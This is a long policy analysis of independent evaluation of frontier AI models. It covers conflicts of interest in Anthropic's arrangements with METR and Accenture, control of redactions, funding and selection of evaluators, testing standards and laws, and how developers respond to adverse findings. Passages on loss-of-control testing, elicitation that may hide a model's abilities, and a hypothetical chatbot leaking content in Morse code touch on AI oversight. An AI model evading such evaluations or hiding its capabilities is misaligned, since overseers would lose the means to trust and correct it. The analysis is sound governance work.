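Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter came out. In October, it announced that METR had begun work inside the company. The two arrangements differ in almost every respect:

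| What to check | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Non-profit organisation | Separate listed company |
| Payment | No payment for its autumn assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic funds the work directly |
| Other business | No commercial partnership reported | Joint business group and joint products |
| Choice of questions | Agreed with Anthropic, which dropped one planned check | Red teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests; unclear who sets priorities |
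| Editorial control | METR publishes its conclusions and Anthropic has no veto | Unclear |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within set categories | Unclear |
| Possible retaliation | Anthropic could end METR's access | Anthropic could end the access, the funding or the other business |
| Personal ties | METR has hired from Anthropic | Colleagues of the evaluators sell services based on Claude |

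Accenture's other business with Anthropic is extensive. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The two companies planned to develop products for banks, hospitals and governments, and to invest in a centre for designing new ones. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this the company's largest deployment ever.

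This arrangement clearly fails the Forum's test on other business. Accenture earns money by persuading companies to use Claude, and a damaging report on Claude's safety would make that harder. Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads Accenture's evaluation work, could keep its evaluators apart from the sales staff. That would reduce the pressure on individual evaluators, but Accenture would still profit from both kinds of work.

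The week before Accenture announced its partnership with Anthropic, it announced a similar deal with OpenAI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). Having both deals makes Accenture less dependent on either company, but it could also give the firm a commercial interest in how the two compare.

Anthropic also could not easily avoid the conflict by hiring another large firm, because the firms that could provide hundreds of evaluators soonest are often the ones that help sell the models. For example, Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026) describes a growing alliance with PwC, one of the world's biggest audit firms.

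Anthropic's own definition of independence is easier for Accenture to meet. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. If Anthropic paid Accenture the full $1 billion over five years, the payments would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue, so it is hard to argue that the firm as a whole depends on the money.

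Financial auditing gives a reason to prefer the Forum's stricter rule. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, which together made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen nevertheless approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and both companies collapsed. Nobody can prove that the fees caused the failure, but a client that provides a tiny part of a firm's income may provide most of the income of the partners and staff assigned to that client.

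Anthropic accepts that paying its evaluator directly is also a problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's position that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, but it does not explain why the first firm Anthropic chose to pay was also a major business partner. Anthropic justifies choosing Accenture by saying that the firm knows how companies use AI in practice, which could help it design realistic tests.

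METR looks much more independent. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the free tokens it received from Anthropic mostly to analyse data, so they were more a work tool than a reward. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic while working with it. Brinsa recounts that when Anthropic wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

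But Anthropic can end METR's access. This may worry an evaluator that accepts no money more than losing a fee would, because without access it would have far less to report. METR has published criticism, so this risk has probably not silenced it, but outsiders cannot know which questions it decided not to press.

### Who decides what the public can read

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, a freedom that Boero (2026) puts in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But according to EconoTimes, Anthropic can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

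METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. It used both rights in its November report. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it found most informative. It added a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not.

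These rights are valuable because, without them, readers might have assumed that METR had only the published evidence and judged its conclusions to be weaker than they were. But readers who know that some evidence is missing still can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

The British Parliament has run into the same limit. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to ask Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. The company refused to give the committee the full report or the redacted information. White accepted that withholding this material makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

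Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish the details. METR was investigating whether AI research is speeding up dangerously, and publishing them could speed it up further. This reason probably also falls within the Forum's categories, which include intellectual property and public safety. It is a weaker reason for refusing to let a few members of Parliament or their advisers read the details in confidence, because they do not develop AI, although any extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

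The main weakness is that the company under evaluation settles disputes about its own secrets. A neutral person with access to the full text could settle them instead. A second evaluator could also examine the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it agrees with METR. Neither change would require Anthropic to publish anything a rival could use.

Evelyn Aswad, a professor of international law at the University of Oklahoma, asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. On the evidence so far, METR's work has given the public information it would otherwise have lacked. But Anthropic still controls access, can narrow the questions and decides on redactions, so the arrangement does not amount to the kind of oversight that banks or nuclear plants are subject to.

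### Shared funders and friends

Other critics think the problem starts before an evaluation begins. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that evaluators, AI companies and charities form one network. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to the charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among all three kinds of organization.

Many of these charities are associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to the movement, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where the team that later became METR worked. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives at the time is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

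Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for a charity and a research centre funded by the movement, and now runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine an oil company's investors funding a charity that pays for environmental inspectors. Most people would not consider those inspectors independent, even if they were all honest.

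He also applies a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff should write down all the details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is good because it depends on what the public would think rather than on how confident staff are in their own honesty. But METR's staff apply it themselves, and they may not be good judges of what an outsider would find suspicious.

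A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who helps found an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not fully guard against several of these conflicts, because its checks miss recent employment and pending job offers, are lenient about family, and allow donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to put pressure on evaluators.

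Some parts of this extreme example resemble real cases. METR examined an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Curi reports that one of the incident's lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

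METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. That answers part of the objection, but a conflict of interest can also arise while someone is discussing an appointment. Curi reports no evidence that this happened or that the marriage affected the findings. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of developers are well placed to judge what models can do.

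An evaluator whose staff had never met anyone at an AI developer would probably know too little to be useful. It also seems fairer to judge an evaluator by its decisions, such as what it tested and left out, than by its staff's personal ties to developers. But outsiders often cannot see those decisions, and then the ties are some of the only evidence they have about its independence.

Critics accuse evaluators of being too close to the companies, which would tend to make them reassure the public. They also accuse evaluators of being too close to a movement that fears catastrophe from AI, which would tend to make them alarm the public. Both can be true of the same organisation, but the biases won't fully cancel out. For instance, an evaluator might exaggerate the danger of loss of control while overlooking more ordinary harms that neither its donors nor the companies asked about. The best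 protection is to have evaluators with different beliefs and funders.

### Who should pay, and who should choose?

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the institutions they oversee. Bak-Coleman notes that the Forum's idea is similar to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for the government, and the companies they oversee cannot send them away. Banks and nuclear operators pay for much of this supervision, but they do so through compulsory fees to a regulator, which they cannot withhold because they dislike a report.

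A levy on AI developers could work in the same way. An evaluator's income would not depend on any one developer's goodwill, and the biggest developers could pay the most. However, a levy requires a law, and someone has to decide how to spend the money. Developers could instead pay voluntarily into a common fund that hires evaluators. This would be quicker to set up and would stop a company from cutting off funding to an evaluator that criticizes it, but the companies could still jointly cut their contributions or fill the fund's board with people friendly to them.

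Neither solution changes who chooses the evaluator. Credit ratings show why that choice matters. Companies and banks that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an issuer could approach several agencies and use the most favourable rating. The agencies gave their top rating to many mortgage-backed securities that later lost much of their value. In 2010 the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to study a system that would assign agencies to issuers, but the commission never introduced one.

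Hiring several evaluators for an AI model therefore helps only if the developer cannot choose which results to publish. The evaluators also need different blind spots, as layers of safeguards do. If three evaluators each catch 60% of unsafe models and their mistakes are independent, together they will catch about 94%. More evaluators will also raise more false alarms, so someone has to investigate when they disagree. The Forum's second condition, which lets evaluators publish their disagreements, would at least make such an investigation possible.

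Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers examine each other's models. Rivals have plenty of expertise and no reason to flatter each other, but they would benefit from exaggerating each other's faults. Developers are also unlikely to show their secrets to the people most able to copy them.

If a regulator assigned evaluators, developers could not choose their own, but the regulator would first have to decide who is qualified, which can create other conflicts of interest. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had approved private bodies verify AI developers. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813*. By July 2026, the bill had become a proposal for a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer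 Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

An independent evaluator may also assess the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A company that passes a narrow audit can advertise that it passed, and most customers will not know what the auditor left out.

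Financial auditing is a partly encouraging example of reform. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required lead partners to rotate, and imposed a waiting period before audit staff could take certain senior jobs with a client. It also created a board to inspect auditors, funded by a levy. However, companies still choose and pay their own auditors. AI developers could adopt most of these rules by contract without a law, including the ban on selling other services, which Accenture would currently break.

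The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

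The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each one helped. Repeating the measurements may have been essential, because auditors knew that someone could catch a false reading. False results would be harder to catch in frontier AI, where two competent evaluators can look at the same evidence and honestly disagree. Random assignment also needs a good supply of evaluators who are qualified to examine any developer, and a regulator would currently have very few to choose from for an assessment of loss of control.

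Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a better system exists, developers could give most of the work to evaluators they have no other business with, pay them in advance for several years, and let someone else decide disputed redactions.

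## Which standards and laws govern the testing?

Rules about testing frontier AI come in three kinds. A method standard describes how to test. A conduct standard covers how evaluators and developers should deal with each other, for example over money and redactions. A legal duty specifies who must test and whether an outsider has to do it.

If bookshops had such rules, a method standard might tell testers to send a chatbot at least 1,000 messages, some of them in code. A conduct standard might forbid the owner to edit the tester's report. A law might require every shop with a chatbot to have it tested, but the law alone would achieve little, because asking the chatbot five polite questions would satisfy it.

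The method standards for testing frontier AI are fairly general, the conduct standards are voluntary, and few laws require outside testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 accept self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some provisions counted in both groups. Only two mention human uplift testing.

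### How to test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes some of the best-known guidance on AI testing, including its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the framework makes testing a core activity throughout a system's life. But companies still choose the tests, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous, so two teams could follow the guidance and run very different exercises. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI distinguishes red teaming by the public, by experts, by a mixture of the two and by people working with AI.

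In January 2026 CAISI, which is part of NIST, also published more specific draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft does not cover red teaming or uplift trials, which are harder to standardise than benchmarks and depend much more on the people involved.

In another project, NIST writes an early version of a standard, called a "zero draft", collects comments and passes it to private standards bodies to develop. One zero draft concerns AI testing. In *Comments for NIST's "Zero Draft" on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, Fryc objects that regulators have not settled how much of a model an auditor may examine. Fryc expects that, without a clear rule, companies will offer the bare minimum of access because of the cost and concerns about security and intellectual property.

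In late 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly issued ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to apply established software-testing practice to AI systems. A separate part on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, was still in preparation at the time.

Companies more often advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. To earn one, a company must show that it has suitable policies, assigns responsibility for risks and reviews its own work. The auditor checks these arrangements but does not test whether a model can, for example, help with a cyberattack, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

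An ISO standard often takes about three years to write. If Anthropic kept releasing a new generation of models every two months, as it did this autumn, it would release 18 in that time. Standards bodies therefore have good reason to write general principles, which last longer but help testers less.

Government institutes can move faster. Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU are among the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 the network published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, its first guidance of this kind.

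At a meeting described by the UK AI Security Institute, participants left open which measurements evaluators should prioritise, what they should publish and how flexible a report template should be. Canada's institute favours as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive details such as datasets on weapons. The UK AI Security Institute reports that France's institute recommends starting with the decision the test is meant to inform.

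Some rules on test methods are already specific enough to follow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires anyone who submits a test to show that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of it. They must also run the test on a frontier model and check the records for technical failures. If a broken tool made the task impossible, every model would score zero and look safe. These checks take little effort and would catch such false negatives.

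### How evaluators and developers should deal with each other

The main conduct standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. AEF-1 applies to outside evaluations in general, while the Forum's five conditions of September 2026 are for evaluators who work inside a developer.

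Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stakes that AI companies hold in it. It must also answer specific questions in the checklist, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the standard. All three were among the Forum's founding members and their staff helped write the standard, so their adoption is weak evidence that others will accept it. However, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

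SecureBio is one example of how AEF-1 can be followed in practice. It withholds information that could help someone cause harm, and it protects developers' intellectual property. But developers may not redact its results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions. It goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions private.

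Bak-Coleman uses real examples to show that the checklist has gaps. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job discussions itself, but that question did not require it to.

AEF-1's rule against control applies only to the developer under evaluation, so it would not stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, one of the organisations in OpenAI's pilots. If Anthropic still holds a stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still assess OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and disclosure may well be enough in this case.

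AEF-1 could easily close the employment gap by asking about the previous 48 months, as the scientific journal *PNAS* does for authors' competing interests, and about pending job offers. A more basic limit is that evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also found that AEF-1 did not fully fit some of the 12 projects it studied, because the standard was designed for outsiders who test developers' systems.

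AI developers give their own account of good practice through the Frontier Model Forum, which lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Its members arrange these assessments "where appropriate", so each developer decides when to have one.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act sets some of the strictest requirements. It applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them and carry out and document adversarial testing, but the Act does not require them to use outside evaluators.

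The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds that requirement for companies that sign its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

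Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own tests. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been properly assessed.
- The developer started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

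Both exceptions are reasonable, but a developer could misuse either. The first depends partly on the new model scoring no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, and its score may hide an improvement if the testing doesn't bring out its full ability. The second lets a developer go without an evaluation if it finds no suitable evaluators, which could happen because it offered them little money and poor access.

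The Code does not define in detail who counts as a qualified external evaluator. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on this question and published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An agreed definition would make it harder for developers to misuse the second exception by rejecting competent applicants.

The Code also applies after a model's release. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against people who test in good faith, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These protections are similar to the safe harbour that the California expert group recommended.

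Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model or take it off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

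The Commission's own tests could go deeper than most outside evaluations. The Act mentions access through a programming interface and other suitable technical means, including source code. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed draft rules that specified this access. The rules would let the Commission examine a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on, and give its evaluators every level of access that the developer's employees have.

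### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, along with transparency reports that cover third-party evaluations. The law does not require such evaluations, so a company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by disclosing that.

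New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies mainly on published safety plans and does not require outside tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment recur in American and international rules.

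California's fines are small for the largest developers. SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. A violation of SB 53 could still embarrass the company, which may matter more to it than the fine.

California legislators have also tried to create a system for outside assessment. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the first version of SB 813, which proposed voluntary checks by private bodies, did not pass that year. In June 2026, Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced that they were amending his SB 813 and her AB 1405 to work together. According to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026), they wanted standards for independent assessments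 of AI models and systems.

Congress has passed few of the many proposals before it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* examines one draft, the Great American AI Act, which combines safety rules for frontier models with pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn has drafted a broader bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, Manatt considers this bill unlikely to advance in its current form but expects parts of it, including those on evaluation, to return in narrower bills.

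Federal pre-emption could raise or lower the standard of testing. A single federal rule would save developers from following different rules in each state, and could require outside tests in every state. But a weak federal rule that overrode state laws would leave Americans with less protection than California already provides.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

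1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

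The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the following ones (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

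The Accord carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A company that openly missed a deadline would probably face only criticism, though one that falsely claimed to comply might break consumer-protection law, which forbids deceptive claims.

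The table compares the main rules. None of the American laws requires outside testing, and joining the instruments that do call for it is voluntary.

| Instrument | Status | Outside testing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | Optional | None |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Sets terms for outside evaluations but does not require them | None |
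| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding; companies choose whether to sign the Code | Code signatories agree to it, with two exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Companies disclose it but need not arrange it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Not compulsory | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
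| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | None |

### What will the auditors audit against?

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules and follows other rules for conducting the audit. The Accord provides neither kind of rule for AI. Its signatories must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess, and each company will write its own standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

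The order of the deadlines has some benefit, because an auditor who arrives early can learn how the company works and point out controls that would be impossible to check. But if the auditor helps write the standards in January, it will be judging its own work in February.

Suppose the bookshop owner promises to have her chatbot audited by the end of the year, and the chatbot reveals a book's ending in one conversation out of 200. An auditor who reads 50 conversations has a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong, while one who reads 1,000 has less than a 1% chance. Hiring either auditor would keep her promise, but she has a reason to prefer the first, who is more likely to report no problems.

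Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the Accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, open methods and independent checks on the auditors. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, adds in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper and less careful competitors.

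Both executives have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025. Strict qualifications could bring firms like theirs more work and keep out small research organisations that know more about frontier models. The executives are still right that the Accord leaves these questions open, but their views on who is qualified deserve more scepticism.

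Accreditation means a recognised body has checked an auditor's competence and impartiality. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. A firm that meets them should be able to judge whether a company follows its own procedures. But its staff may not know how to bring out a model's full ability or be able to tell whether a plan for making a virus would work. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and audit professionals have different skills and that neither can automatically assess everything.

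Desai describes a new joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a common type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of the agents. This could be a useful model for the Accord, but auditors of frontier developers would also have to examine how a company monitors its models during training.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit evaluators and fund their work, so that developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly. This would also give the clearinghouse a lot of power. If it misjudged who was competent, good evaluators could lose both their accreditation and their income.

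Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the federal FRONTIER Act bill but argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. An auditor hired in December cannot reliably work out why a company dismissed a warning in March if nobody recorded the reason.

### What companies' own frameworks promise

Until there is a shared standard, an auditor could compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own safety framework, but only if the framework is precise enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% on one it partly addressed, and 100% on one it fulfilled perfectly.

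The table shows the overall scores and the scores for two of the four areas. "Risk identification" covers how a company looks for risks. "Risk analysis and evaluation" covers how much risk it accepts and how it turns that limit into measurable thresholds.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
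| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement in other areas by copying competitors, but even the best commitments on acceptable risk and thresholds are weak.

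Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 companies between 0% and 10% on open-ended red teaming, the search for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Amazon and G42 mention that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for emerging ones, but no company commits to a process for finding them. The scores reflect only what the companies' frameworks promise, so companies may do such work without getting credit for it. Anthropic, for example, got no credit for the open-ended red teaming it described in 2022.

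The scores have other limits. They measure whether a commitment exists, so a company could score well with a threshold that is much too high. A company may also do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised to share its test results. The scoring involves judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

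The ranking is therefore less useful than the details. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. An auditor cannot easily show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. The law may even encourage vague promises, since precise ones make a company easier to fine.

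### Should standards come now or later?

The case for waiting to make tests compulsory is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the most important risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. If regulators make a poor test compulsory, developers will spend time and money on passing it, and a pass may give the public false confidence.

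Tests also go out of date. OpenAI points out that many early evaluations tested a model like a chatbot, by asking a question and judging the answer. Current models use tools and work through many steps. A detailed standard written then would have had testers checking the wrong things. OpenAI benefits from flexible rules, but this history supports its point.

Desai adds that expensive assessments could exclude smaller companies. This is a good reason to match the requirements to the risk, but a weak reason to delay rules for the Accord's six signatories, which can easily afford the assessments.

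The case for setting standards now is that companies are already hiring auditors and publishing results. Without a standard, customers and governments cannot tell a careful assessment from a superficial one, and careful evaluators may lose work to cheaper ones. If standards come later, companies that have spent years with a friendly auditor and a narrow set of tests will probably resist changing them.

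The argument about immature science applies mainly to test methods. Standards of conduct, such as that an evaluator should disclose a job offer from the company it is evaluating or that a developer should not delete an unfavourable result, don't depend on a reliable test for loss of control. They could become compulsory now, with AEF-1 as a starting point once its gaps are closed.

Regulators could also introduce reporting rules now. These could require the full test records that Casper and Mindermann recommend, along with the number of attempts and the evaluator's level of access. If a test later turned out to be poor, readers could at least see which results depended on it. Requiring basic quality checks, such as showing that someone can complete the task, carries little risk of creating a mistake that is hard to undo.

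Compulsory pass marks are harder to justify. They make most sense where researchers have a fairly clear threat model and can compare test results with human performance, as in some biology and cybersecurity tasks. For loss of control, it would be better to require developers to test for it and explain their reasoning, without setting a pass mark. Any required test should be reviewed within a year or so, and part of it should stay private.

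## What happens after an outside evaluator reports a problem?

Developers rarely document a specific response when outside evaluators report a serious problem with a frontier model. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, found no such response to 86% of the significant risks that outsiders had reported.

### How the study counted responses

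The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, of which the researchers classed 211 as adverse. A finding counted as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard according to developers' own safety frameworks. Using the developers' frameworks was sensible because it makes it harder for a company to reply that the evaluator was worried about the wrong thing.

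Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of these, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings had such a response.

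Governments did little more. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The study's main limit is that it counts a repair as no response if the company made it privately or didn't credit the evaluator. Suppose an outside tester tells the bookshop owner that her chatbot gives away endings in Morse code. She adds a filter the next day and announces only that the chatbot now works better. The study would count this fix as no response. A company may have a good reason to stay quiet, since describing the repair can help attackers work out the weakness.

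The share of findings that companies dealt with could therefore be much higher than 14%. If they had fixed half of the other 154 without saying so, the share would be 57% and the public record would be the same. Some findings were recent, and a company might need more than three months to fix a difficult problem. Casper has argued elsewhere for deeper outside testing, and deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement.

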